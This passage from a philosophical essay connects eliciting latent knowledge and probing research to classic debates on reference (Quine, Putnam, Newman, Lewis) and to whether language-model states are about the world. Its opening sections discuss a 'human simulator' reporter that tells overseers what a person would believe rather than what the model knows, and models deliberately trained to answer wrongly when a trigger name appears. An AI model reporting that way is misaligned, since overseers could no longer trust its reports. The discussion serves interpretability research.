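We therefore train a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" We train it on cases where people know the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do well on these cases. A *direct translator* answers from the part of the predictor's state that corresponds to the diamond. A *human simulator* uses the state to work out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

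| What happens | A person watching believes | Translator's answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond is there | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | The diamond is gone | No | No |
| The thief leaves a picture of the diamond | The diamond is there | No | Yes |

If the training data contains only cases like the first two, both reporters get a perfect score, and more examples of the same kind don't help tell them apart. If the third case gets in by accident and people label it wrongly, training will favour the simulator.

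Christiano and colleagues tried to find a training method that would favour the translator, and looked for a counterexample to each proposal. Preferring the simpler reporter could fail if the predictor describes the vault in terms very different from ours, because a translation may then be longer than a model of a person. Penalising reporters for computation time would count against simulating a person's reasoning, but a good translation might take even longer to compute. They did not find a method that worked in every case they could imagine. As with green and grue, the preference for one hypothesis has to come from something other than the data.

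In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues later tried to do without human answers. They looked for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should if the probe measures truth. This worked fairly well on ordinary questions. But in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of a question can meet the same condition. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each text, the method often produced a probe that detected which word was added instead of the answer.

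In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, so they knew when the output would be wrong. Probes trained on prompts without Bob could usually still recover the right answer when he appeared. This is good evidence that probes can sometimes recover information that a model's output leaves out. It doesn't rule out that the probe is a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe rather than what the model knows. Those answers differ only where people are mistaken, and the researchers knew all the answers in this experiment.

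Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) came closer to the original proposal with *LatentQA*, in which a language model learns to answer questions in plain English about another model's internal activity. Its training answers also come from cases that people can check. Another approach, which needs no translation, looks for signs that the predictor expects to see a diamond for a different internal reason than usual. Such signs could reveal the picture even if nobody can identify the new reason.

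### Real features or useful ones?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a realist view of what researchers find inside networks. They think a network that generalises contains one true explanation of its own behaviour, which they call its *ur-explanation*. Researchers' explanations are faithful to the extent that they match the network's activity at every layer, not just its output.

They support this with a version of the *no-miracles argument*, which Hilary Putnam made famous. He argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's success on new data would likewise be a miracle if its internal variables did not capture some real structure. They also argue that it would be a miracle if a researcher's explanation correctly predicted the activity at each layer and the effects of interventions without being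 close to the ur-explanation.

This is a good reason to think there is something to find, but a weaker reason to think it is unique. The rival accounts of the XOR network passed their tests without a miracle, because the tests did not distinguish them. A realist can reply that they are all partial descriptions of a single computation. That is true if the computation is the complete record of every multiplication, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not consider such a record a good explanation. They also accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts people already have and on what they want to use the explanation for. So the dispute is mostly about whether any of the shorter descriptions is privileged.

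Instrumentalists think that no single list of features is the correct one. Paulo and Belrose regard such a list as "a pragmatically useful decomposition" of a network's activity, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes of autoencoder to see which suits the task. On this view, we need not ask whether GPT-2 really has a concept of Einstein or only of scientists, fame and Germany. A single Einstein feature may be more useful for stopping a model from mentioning him, and the separate features for studying how it treats nationalities.

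Joshi and colleagues object that usefulness in one setting is not enough, since probes based on such features have failed when the inputs changed. To predict when a feature will stop working, we have to know something about why it works. They favour a structuralist position between the two. When the available interventions cannot tell several explanations apart, a structuralist accepts what those explanations have in common and makes no claim about the rest.

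This seems right for features, but it helps little with the vault. The translator and the simulator agree on every case that people can check, so an instrumentalist has no reason to prefer either, and a structuralist can accept only the answers they share. Someone who wants to know whether the diamond is still there needs an intervention or an assumption that distinguishes the translator from the simulator.

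## Do a learner's terms refer to anything beyond its model?

The direct translator in the vault example answers from whichever part of the predictor's state is about the diamond. This assumes that some part of that state is about the diamond and not about, say, the light reaching the camera. In the two-lamp example, it was similarly unclear whether the learner's word "switch" referred to the electrician's timer or to nothing. Philosophers have mostly asked this question about language, and some concluded that neither the evidence nor anything a speaker says could settle what a word refers to.

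### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist learning an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". In further tests, people accept the word whenever a rabbit is in view and reject it otherwise. But whenever a rabbit is in view, so are an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. "Gavagai" might refer to any of these, and pointing won't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it.

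The linguist could point at an ear, then at the tail, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. An ear and a tail belong to one rabbit but are two parts. To ask the question, however, the linguist must already have translated "is the same as", and there are two ways to do it:

| | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| "Gavagai" | rabbit | undetached rabbit part |
| The phrase for "is the same as" | is the same as | is part of the same animal as |
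| The answer about the ear and the tail | yes | yes |

Quine thought that we could always adjust the rest of the dictionary in this way. In 1975 the philosopher Gareth Evans objected that speakers also combine words. If "gavagai" refers to parts and "white" describes parts, then a brown rabbit with one white foot should count as a "white gavagai", but speakers would presumably say it doesn't. We can retranslate "white" as "part of a white animal", but Evans argued that a good account of how people combine words would not need such repairs. This is a reason to prefer the first dictionary, though Quine could accept it as a reason of convenience and still deny that any further fact makes that dictionary correct.

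Quine later found a more general method. A *proxy function* pairs every object with exactly one other object, its proxy. In one of his examples, the proxy of each physical thing is the rest of the universe. We then reinterpret every term to apply to the proxies of the things it originally applied to, so "Fido" refers to Fido's proxy and "barks" applies to the proxies of things that bark. "Fido barks" now means that the rest of the universe, without Fido, is the proxy of something that barks, which is true exactly when Fido barks.

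In *Ontological Relativity* (1968), Quine concluded that we cannot say absolutely what a term refers to. We can only translate it into a background language whose words we take for granted, just as we can give an object's position only relative to some system of coordinates. If someone asks what the background language's words refer to, we can translate them into a third language, but in practice we stop at our own language and take its words at face value. It is true that "rabbit" in English refers to rabbits, but the linguist would learn little from that.

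### Permuting three objects

Hilary Putnam used a similar construction in an argument against realism. Suppose the world contains only three objects, lamp 1, lamp 2 and the switch. We leave the objects where they are but change what each expression refers to, replacing lamp 1 with lamp 2, lamp 2 with the switch, and the switch with lamp 1.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
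|---|---|---|
| "Lamp 1" | lamp 1 | lamp 2 |
| "Lamp 2" | lamp 2 | the switch |
| "The switch" | the switch | lamp 1 |
| "Is a lamp" | lamp 1, lamp 2 | lamp 2, the switch |
| "Is hidden" | the switch | lamp 1 |
| "Controls" | (switch, lamp 1), (switch, lamp 2) | (lamp 1, lamp 2), (lamp 1, switch) |

"The switch controls lamp 2" is still true, because the pair (lamp 1, switch) is on the new list for "controls". "Lamp 1 is hidden" is still false, because lamp 2 is not on the new list for "is hidden". "There are exactly two lamps" also remains true.

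The method works for every sentence. If *h* is the permutation, then

(*a*, *b*) is in *R* exactly when (*h*(*a*), *h*(*b*)) is in *h*(*R*),

so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences built with "not" and "and" keep theirs because they depend only on the simpler sentences inside them. "Every" and "some" cause no trouble either, because *h* reaches each object exactly once. Three objects have six permutations, so there are five alternatives to the usual interpretation. For ten objects there would be more than three million.

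So far, the method preserves only which sentences are actually true. One might hope to expose a strange interpretation by asking what would be true in other circumstances. Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) blocks this by letting the referents vary with the circumstances:

| Circumstances | "Cat" refers to | "Mat" refers to | "A cat is on a mat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true |
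| A cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | false |

The sentence is true in exactly the circumstances in which we would call it true. But the first row describes the actual world, so "cat" actually refers to cherries. Putnam proved in the book's appendix that one can reinterpret a whole language like this. (He gave different versions of the argument in different places, as Iseda (1997) notes in *Putnam's model theoretic argument*.)

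### An ideal theory that could not be false

Most people would reply that we can see lamps and cats, so the words for them cannot be reinterpreted. Putnam therefore constructed another version of his argument that does not reinterpret words for observable things.

Putnam's target was *metaphysical realism*, the view that the world is independent of our descriptions and that even a theory that passes every possible test might be false. He had been a prominent realist himself. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, his earlier realism relied on the idea that different theories can refer to the same things.

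*Models and Reality* (Putnam 1980) begins with a puzzle that the logician Thoralf Skolem presented in 1922. Set theory proves that there are too many real numbers to pair off with the whole numbers. But by the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, the axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, also have a model with no more objects than there are whole numbers. (A *model* here is a collection of objects, with an interpretation under which every sentence of the theory is true.) This isn't a contradiction, because the pairing between the model's real numbers and its whole numbers exists only outside the model. But the existence of such a model means that the axioms cannot guarantee that "set" has the meaning mathematicians intended.

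Putnam extended this to the whole of science:

1. Imagine an ideal theory *T* that predicts every observation correctly and is as simple, elegant and plausible as anyone could wish.
2. *T* is consistent, so by Gödel's completeness theorem it has a model.
3. The model contains a stand-in for every observable thing. Replace each stand-in with the thing itself, so that words such as "red" and "touches" apply correctly to everything we can observe.
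4. Pair off the rest of the model with the rest of the world, and let each theoretical term apply to whatever is paired with its original referents.

The last step comes from an earlier lecture, *Realism and Reason* (Putnam, 1977). This step requires a model of the same size as the world, and other theorems show that one exists if the world is infinite and *T* implies that it is.

*T* is now true of the world under an interpretation that agrees with every observation. A realist will object that this is not the interpretation we intended. Putnam asks what could make it unintended, since it fits all the evidence and everything we believe. If nothing does, then *T* is true under every intended interpretation and so is simply true, and the realist's claim that an ideal theory might still be false makes no sense.

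Suppose the electrician opens the wall and finds only a brick. Putnam's method lets "the switch" refer to the brick and "controls" to the two pairs (brick, lamp 1) and (brick, lamp 2). We can choose the moments at which the brick counts as "up" so that the copying rates are correct. "A hidden switch controls both lamps" is then true.

Interventions don't help determine what a learner's terms refer to, although they settled which model of the lamps was right. Putnam considers a learner that knows the probability of every observable result of every possible action, to any precision it can measure. A model can agree with all of these facts too. If the learner appeals to what *would* have happened, the words it uses also need an interpretation.

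The argument is less technical than the theorems from logic make it look. Lewis (1984) points out in *Putnam's Paradox* that *T* doesn't have to be ideal. Any consistent theory is true under some interpretation as long as the world has enough things in it, so a consistent theory could be wrong only about how many things there are.

### Newman's objection to Russell

Lewis notes that the mathematician Max Newman anticipated this argument in 1928. Newman was reviewing Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), which held that we know only the *structure* of the world beyond our perceptions. On Russell's view, for example, we can infer that the causes of high and low notes form a series, but not what those causes are like in themselves.

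In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) explains structure with a map of who knows whom in a group of people. The map has a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other. Although people are nothing like dots and knowing someone is nothing like a line, the group and the map have the same structure, because we can match people with dots so that two people know each other exactly when a line joins their dots.

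If, as Russell claimed, we know only the structure of the unperceived world, then all we can say about it is that *some* relation among its parts gives it structure *W*. Newman objected that this is trivial, because any collection has a relation with any structure we like if it has the right number of members. Four things form 16 ordered pairs, and logicians count any set of pairs as a relation, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 relations among them. These include every pattern that four things could form. On Russell's view, we would therefore know only how many things there are in the unperceived world.

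Russell might have answered that most of these relations are fictitious, since the members of the pairs have nothing in common except that someone listed them. Newman considered four events named *a*, α, β and γ, and a relation that holds between *a* and each of the others. It seems fictitious, but the same pairs also stand in a real relation, because their names come from different alphabets. Russell could then reply only that some relations are more *important* than others. But if we know only which things two relations connect, we can't compare their importance. Newman concluded that we have to know at least one relation directly, such as what it is for two events to be causal neighbours. We then know something about the world besides its structure.

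Readers have usually taken Russell's letter to Newman of 24 April 1928 as a concession. Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the published text is missing a "not", and restoring it would change our reading of how Russell understood the challenge.

The objection also applies to a popular account of scientific terms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* explains that, on this account, "electron" means whatever plays the role our theory gives to electrons. To form the theory's *Ramsey sentence*, we replace each theoretical term with a variable and state that something fits. For the lamps, it would be roughly "there is something with two states, and a relation it has to both lamps, such that…". This sentence has the same observable consequences as Model A, so it does more than state how many things there are.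 But if those consequences are true, it adds only that the world contains enough things, so the brick can fill the role.

### Just more theory?

These arguments assume that the only thing connecting words to the world is our wish for what we say to be true. Lewis traces the assumption to a sensible account of how we introduce single words. A detective who thinks that one person committed several murders might call that person Jack the Ripper. The name then refers to whoever did what the detective describes, in words that already have referents. *Global descriptivism* applies this to all our words at once, so that no words are left over to start from. Lewis thinks Putnam's argument refutes global descriptivism, and that we should add a further constraint on reference. (According to *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Lewis's own account was more sophisticated, and he discussed global descriptivism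 as a simplified stand-in for it.)

Causation is an obvious candidate for what determines a term's reference. Putnam and Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that a name can refer through a chain of uses leading back to an original naming, even if nobody in the chain can describe the thing correctly. Other philosophers proposed that a term refers to the main source of the beliefs we express with it. On that view, "the switch" would refer to whatever makes the lamps agree, which rules out the brick because it does nothing to the lamps. If the timer makes them agree, the learner has been referring to the timer all along, with some false beliefs about it.

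Putnam replies that a causal theory of reference is "just more theory". Suppose we add the sentence "'the switch' refers to whatever causes the lamps to agree". Putnam's method reinterprets "causes" and "refers" along with everything else, so the new sentence is also true of the brick. The sentence excludes the brick only if "causes" already refers to causation, and he thinks nobody can explain how it does without "metaphysical glue".

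Lewis, following Michael Devitt, answers that this confuses a condition with a description of it. The causal theorist requires that words actually stand in the right causal relation to their referents, not just that the sentence about causes be true under some interpretation. Similarly, a tree has one ring for each year because of how trees grow, and would have the same rings if nobody had ever described them.

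Putnam can always ask what the words in each new answer refer to, and anyone who keeps answering will eventually have to repeat themselves. Lewis thinks this shows only that the rules of debate favour a sceptic. The causal theorist may lose the debate and still have described the reference relation correctly, in words that refer because of that relation.

Putnam's deeper reason is that "the world does not pick models or interpret languages", so we have to interpret our languages ourselves. Lewis thinks the paradox refutes this, because what we say and think does not even determine how our words get their referents. He also finds Putnam inconsistent, because Putnam allows that a mind with a supernatural power to grasp objects could refer to them, and objects only that positing such a power would be bad science. But if a theory about holding a cat in our hands is just more theory, a theory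 about grasping it with a special mental power should count as just more theory too.

Lewis seems to be right about the logic. Putnam has shown that no description fixes its own interpretation, but something other than a description could still fix it. However, the causal theory is incomplete until it says which causes count. The lamps' behaviour also depends on the wiring and the power station, and most people's beliefs about electrons come from textbooks. Specifying the relevant causes is the main problem for theories of content, including those that philosophers now apply to neural networks.

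On a causal theory, a learner's terms can also refer to things it would not expect. Putnam considers a brain in a vat, with a computer supplying all its experiences. The brain has never had any causal contact with Vienna, so when it thinks "I am in Vienna", the word "Vienna" presumably refers to whatever part of the program produces its "Vienna" experiences. The thought could then be true even if the vat is somewhere else. Lewis accepts this for particular thoughts but points out that the brain might still be badly wrong about much else.

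### Natural properties

Lewis preferred a different constraint, which he took from G. H. Merrill. Most collections of things in the world are arbitrary, and only a few reflect real similarities. Lewis called those few *natural* and thought they were more *eligible* as referents of our words.

Eligibility is a matter of degree. Silver things form a more eligible class than metal things, which are more eligible than green things, which are more eligible than Goodman's grue things. Even grue things are far more eligible than a random collection. The most natural properties are those physicists regard as fundamental, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of these. This resembles measuring simplicity by the length of a program, except that program length depends on the choice of programming language, whereas Lewis thinks the world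 itself provides the basic vocabulary.

The correct interpretation best balances making our beliefs true against giving our words eligible referents. "Grue" can still refer to grue things, because no better candidate fits what we say about it. Suppose the learner believes that a mechanical switch with two positions controls the lamps, but a timer actually controls them. Interpreting the learner's sentences as being about the brick makes them all true, but only by using arbitrary lists of pairs. Interpreting them as being about the timer makes one or two false, but lets "controls" refer to a real causal relation. On Lewis's view, the learner is therefore talking about the timer.

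This also means an ideal theory can be false, because it might be true only under interpretations with ineligible referents. Putnam called the idea "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". He could again object that "eligible" is one more word to reinterpret, and Lewis answers, as before, that the referents have to *be* eligible, whatever the word "eligible" refers to.

Eligibility does not settle every case. Lewis admits that parts and stages of rabbits seem only slightly less eligible than rabbits, if at all, so he has no firm answer about "gavagai". Eligibility also cannot help when a permutation preserves every natural property and relation, as some would in a perfectly symmetrical world. And a learner has no way to identify natural properties apart from doing physics as well as it can, so its basic terms may still fail to match them.

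### Which relations count?

Structural realists need an answer to Newman too. In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall revived the idea that science gives us knowledge of the world's structure, to explain why so much survives when theories change. Augustin Fresnel thought light was a vibration in an ether and worked out how much of it glass reflects. Physicists later gave up the ether, but Fresnel's equations follow from Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Worrall concluded that Fresnel had been wrong about what light is but right about its structure.

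If being right about structure means only that some relation satisfies the equations, Newman's objection applies, and Fresnel was right about little more than his measurements. Structural realists can avoid this by restricting which relations count, for instance to natural relations in Lewis's sense or to causal ones. The claim that some *natural* relation satisfies Fresnel's equations is not trivial. But as Newman foresaw, anyone who makes it is no longer saying that we know only structure, since being natural or causal is not a structural property.

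*Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* suggests ranking relations by the order in which we found them. Newman could construct his relation between letters of different alphabets only after using the original structure to name the events, so the new relation depends on the old one and we can dispense with it. This would explain why nobody takes such relations seriously. But the ranking is determined by which relations the learner started with, so, like Goodman's appeal to entrenched words, it would favour bad relations if the learner started with those.

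The restricted version still seems worth having, because it lets us say that two learners with different pictures of light have found the same causal pattern. But it doesn't explain how either learner's words came to refer to causal relations, so structural realism depends on some other answer to Putnam.

### Reference from inside a theory

Putnam himself concluded that the problem arises only if we imagine that we could know everything about how to use a language and still have to find out what its words refer to. Following Michael Dummett, he proposed that to understand a sentence is to know what would verify it. On this view, we don't first need a relation between words and a world beyond all description.

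Putnam called his position *internal realism*. On this view, we can say that "cat" refers to cats, and that an interpretation on which it refers to dogs is wrong because we do not intend "cat" to refer to dogs. Putnam thinks the metaphysical realist can't give this answer, because the words "cat" and "dog" in it would need an interpretation too. An internal realist uses those words in a language they already understand and doesn't need to interpret them further, much as Quine stops asking for interpretations once he reaches the home language.

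This does not make every theory true, since false theories still fail tests. Putnam also thinks that a statement can be true even if not all ideal theories would agree on it. Our statements about earthquakes are true or false even if some rational beings have no word for earthquakes. He accepts that some facts are "soft" and depend partly on decisions. If aliens had a successful mathematics without the axiom of choice, which most of our mathematicians accept, he doesn't think that either side would have to be mistaken.

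Lewis objects that this gives up too much. Even if Putnam's argument worked, there would still be a world with parts that nobody made up, and interpretations that connect our words to them. The only trouble would be that there were too many such interpretations. So the argument threatens the realist's account of language, but not the claim that the world is independent of us. (In the 1990s Putnam gave up the idea that truth depends on what we can verify.)

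### Three objects or seven?

Putnam had another argument, which does not depend on logic's strange models, and which he continued to defend. He imagined a world "à la Carnap", after the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, that contains three individuals, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃. Carnap would say that it contains three objects. Some Polish logicians held that any two objects also have a *sum*, an object that has both of them as parts. They would count seven:

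*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₁ + *x*₂, *x*₁ + *x*₃, *x*₂ + *x*₃, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃.

If we count each individual as a sum of one, *n* individuals have 2ⁿ − 1 sums. According to Putnam's *conceptual relativity*, we can correctly say that there are *n* objects or that there are 2ⁿ − 1, each relative to a different way of using "object", and it makes no sense to ask how many there *really* are.

The two descriptions translate into each other. In the Polish language, Carnap's "objects" are the three objects with no smaller parts. To translate in the other direction, Carnap can use the 3³ = 27 lists of three individuals, with repetitions allowed. He can treat two lists as the same if they contain the same individuals, so that (*x*₁, *x*₁, *x*₂) is the same as (*x*₂, *x*₁, *x*₂). This leaves seven lists, one for each sum. Three contain only one individual, three contain two and one contains all three.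 One sum is part of another if every individual on its list is also on the other's. Carnap can then translate any question about the seven objects into one about the three individuals.

This is a looser kind of translation than adding definitions for new predicates, because it also constructs new objects. Anyone who accepts it as a test of whether two descriptions are equivalent will say that Carnap and the Polish logicians agree about the world but use "object" differently. The example is then hardly more surprising than the fact that the same room can be described as containing six people or three couples.

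A metaphysical realist can also reject the translation and say that one count is right. Lewis believed in sums and wrote of an object consisting of the coffee in his cup, some ink, a sparrow and his left shoe, so he would presumably have counted seven. On this view, Carnap's lists reproduce what the Polish logicians say about sums but are not sums. The disagreement is the same as the one about whether "at rest" only means "moving at some speed relative to Sirius". No observation could settle it, and it is hard to say what would be different if the other side were right.

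Putnam's 1977 lecture gives a more serious case, a world that is a straight line. In one description, the line consists of points. In another, there are only segments with some length, and "points" are a way of talking about sets of segments. In a third, the only segments are those with rational endpoints, and there are as many of these as whole numbers. Physics offers similar choices, since we can treat points in space-time as objects or as properties. Putnam concluded that if so much depends on the description, a realist who accepts all these descriptions as equivalent can no longer say what the world itself is like.

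That does not follow if the descriptions have enough in common. All three give the same account of what happens in every segment with rational ends, and Putnam himself describes segments as "a suitable set of 'invariants'". Similarly, Carnap and the Polish logicians agree that three things have no smaller parts. The number of objects depends on the description, but some facts about them do not.

But a translation can succeed without giving every word a single referent. In the description without points, we can replace a point with a set of segments that shrink towards it, each half as long as the last. We could also make each segment a third as long as the last. Either set can do everything we need the point to do, and nothing about the line determines which one "the point" refers to.

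## Are the internal states of neural networks about the world?

Many language models learn only from text and never see the places it describes. Yet in 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes could read the approximate latitude and longitude of a city from a language model's internal activity when its name appeared in the input. The model therefore contains something like a map. Suppose we ask it for the capital of Poland and it answers "Warsaw". We can then ask:

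1. Does the word "Warsaw" in the answer refer to the city?
2. Does the internal state with Warsaw's coordinates represent where the city is?
3. If either of them is about Warsaw, does that content belong to the model, or do people lend it?

These questions can have different answers. A photocopier can print words that refer to Warsaw without having any internal state about Warsaw. A rat has no words, but cells in its brain seem to map its surroundings. The dots on a paper map are about cities only because people use them that way.

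In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a well-known reason for scepticism. They imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns from patterns in the signals to imitate one of the correspondents. It has never come across a coconut, so its signal for "coconut" seems to mean nothing to it. A model trained only on text seems to be in the same position.

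### Do a model's words refer?

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) compare two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants happen to trace it in the sand. In the other, a student called Luke writes it after reading it in an article, the only thing he has ever read about Peano. Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved the theorem, while the ants have said nothing. Similarly, someone whose only belief about Warsaw is that it is the capital of Hungary can still say something false about Warsaw.

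Mandelkern and Linzen use the causal theory of reference to answer the objection that a language model receives only strings of symbols. On this theory, if Luke has never met Peano and could not tell him from Gödel, he still refers to Peano when he uses the name, because its history leads back to Peano. The strings a model receives come from people who were using them to refer to things, and this history may be enough for the model's words to refer, even if the model has no access to it. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the right way, and whether it would need at least an implicit intention to use words as others do.

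In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply in the same journal, Gary Ostertag argues that history alone cannot settle what a word refers to. For example, the presence of H₂O when people learned and used "water" doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because oxygen was present every time too. Deferring to chemists, who use "water" for pure samples of H₂O, doesn't settle the question either, because they also use the word for impure samples, and we would have to explain which of their uses count. City names have the same problem, since anyone who has been to Warsaw has also been to some part of Warsaw. Ostertag also points out that Kripke himself required each new speaker to *intend* to use a name for the same thing as the person they learned it from.

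The objection about oxygen shows that history alone does not determine what a word refers to, but the additional factor need not be an intention. On Lewis's account, a word's referent also has to fit what speakers say with the word. People say that water freezes at 0°C and that Warsaw has nearly two million inhabitants, which is true of water and the whole city but not of oxygen or a single street. Language models write the same sentences, so if this requirement rules out oxygen as the referent of "water" when we use the word, it could also do so when they use it. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference does not require deferring to others, but he doubts both conditions.

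Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that intentions are indispensable to meaning. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners will take her to mean the cricket bat, but most of us would still judge that she said something false. What she said therefore depends on what she intended. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because any string of sounds could belong to infinitely many languages, and something about the speaker has to determine which one is in use.

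They allow these intentions to be implicit, as a child's are, but argue that language models lack even implicit ones. Training teaches a model to predict tokens, many of which are fragments of words with no meaning of their own. They also say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant. That is true of the vector the model starts with, but not of the vectors in later layers. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a study of the language model BERT in which the vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. We could make a similar check on a map of cities by testing whether "Cambridge" ends up near London or near Boston.

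Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. The vector for "Cambridge" is not obviously an intention, but it does influence what the model writes next. So whether the model's words have meaning on their account depends largely on whether its internal states are about anything.

### Who supplies the meaning?

If the outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why they are so useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers give them *ersatz* meaning by treating them as if a competent speaker had written them. When a model writes that a bat is a mammal that can fly, we choose the interpretation that makes the sentence relevant and true. We could do the same with the ants' trail.

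Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggested in 2024 that the meaning of a language model's output might come from the people who wrote its training text. A photocopy of a book is meaningful because the book was, even though the copier has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a copier preserves its input, while a language model assembles new sentences. They also imagine a community that writes the same sentences as we do but means something quite different by them. A model trained on that community's texts would end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on ours, so what the sentences mean cannot have affected its training.

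This is much like Putnam's reinterpretation of a whole language. It shows that a model's weights alone do not determine what its words mean, but anyone who thinks history determines reference already accepts that. On that view, the two models' words refer to different things because they come from different communities.

A model's states could also get their content through people without depending on anyone to interpret them. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only through others. Their thoughts are still about uranium, whether or not anyone interprets them. For a model's map to be about cities in this sense, its states would have to be about cities even if nobody ever examined the network.

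### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything to the computer itself. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up characters and find more characters, but never learns what they stand for. Modern networks calculate with vectors instead of symbols, but a vector that is related only to other vectors has the same problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the *vector grounding problem*.

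Adding pictures to a network's training data does not explain what makes its internal states about the world. If a device recorded everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, a network trained to continue the recordings would connect the word "Warsaw" to the sights and sounds of Warsaw. But these are also representations, and we would still have to explain what makes them about the city.

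Drawing on theories of how brain states come to be about things, Coelho Mollo and Millière propose two conditions. A state represents something if

- it carries information about that thing, and
- evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carried that information.

Carrying information about something is not enough to represent it, since smoke carries information about fire without representing it. Information also doesn't explain how a representation can be wrong. Some cells at the back of the brain respond to edges in what we see, and evolution preserved them because detecting edges was useful. If one responds when there is no edge, it has failed to do what evolution selected it for, so we can call its response a mistake.

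The network's map plausibly meets the first condition. People travel between cities and write about them, so where the cities are affects what the texts say. This connection is less direct than for edges, because people also write about places that are far away, imaginary or long gone.

The second condition depends on training. A model first learns to predict text, and this training rewards predicting the likely next word whether or not the resulting text is true. Developers then usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers, and the raters are often told to prefer accurate ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a state represents Warsaw's location if it survives this second stage because it helps the model give that location correctly. They think text prediction alone might be enough in limited cases, such as a network that tracks the board to predict moves in a game.

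But raters reward what they *believe* is accurate. If most of them think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will favour that answer. The selected states might therefore carry information about people's beliefs, as with the reporter in the vault example that gave the answer a person would believe. Because these beliefs are usually true, states that carry information about beliefs and states that carry information about the world usually give the same answer, so the history of ratings may not determine which kind the model has.

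Training a model to act could reduce this ambiguity. In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss "vision language action" models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language, the positions of a robot's body and records of its movements. They argue that training selects at least some of these models' states because those states help the robot change the world in a particular way. If a delivery robot learns from whether it reaches the right address, its training depends on where the address is, whatever anyone believes. The argument is weaker if the robot only learns to imitate recorded movements, because success then affects its training only through the choice of recordings.

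A body is therefore not enough to ground a language model's states. In an earlier system called SayCan, a language model broke instructions into steps for a robot, but nobody trained the model on whether the robot succeeded. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot's movements did nothing to ground the model's states.

Systems with several parts also raise the question of which part has the content. If an agent looks up Warsaw in an online atlas and saves the coordinates to a file, the language model, the file or the whole system might represent the location. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different parts may get their content in different ways.

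### When does a map represent cities?

Another approach starts from *structural correspondence*, which pairs internal states with things outside the network so that relations among the states match relations among the things. For example, the states for neighbouring cities might be close together. Newman showed, in his objection to Russell, that such correspondences are trivially easy to find if any relation counts.

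In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) therefore argues that a correspondence gives a state content only if the system *exploits* it. This involves two tests, which he takes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea:

- *Causal sensitivity:* the system's processing has to respond to the internal relation. Differences in colour between brain cells might happen to match something outside, but no process in the brain responds to them.
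- *Success relevance:* how well the system does its task has to depend on how closely the internal relation matches the external one. Distances between states of a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not explain how the frog catches flies.

To see how this answers Newman, suppose a network stores one number each for Lisbon, Paris, Warsaw and Moscow, with higher numbers further east. It decides which of two cities is further east by comparing their numbers. The numbers also correspond to four teacups in a row on a shelf. And if we shuffle the numbers among the cities, they still match *some* relation between the cities, since we can always make up a list with the cities in the new order. But shuffling affects the network's answers:

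| How the numbers are assigned | Correct answers about the six pairs |
|---|---|
| In the true order from west to east | 6 |
| With Paris and Warsaw swapped | 5 |
| In reverse order | 0 |
| Average over all 24 possible orders | 3 |

The network's success depends on how well the numbers match the cities' real order, and moving the teacups doesn't affect it. The two tests therefore exclude the teacups and the made-up lists, but only because they rely on causes and success, not just structure. Newman had said that Russell would also need something more than structure.

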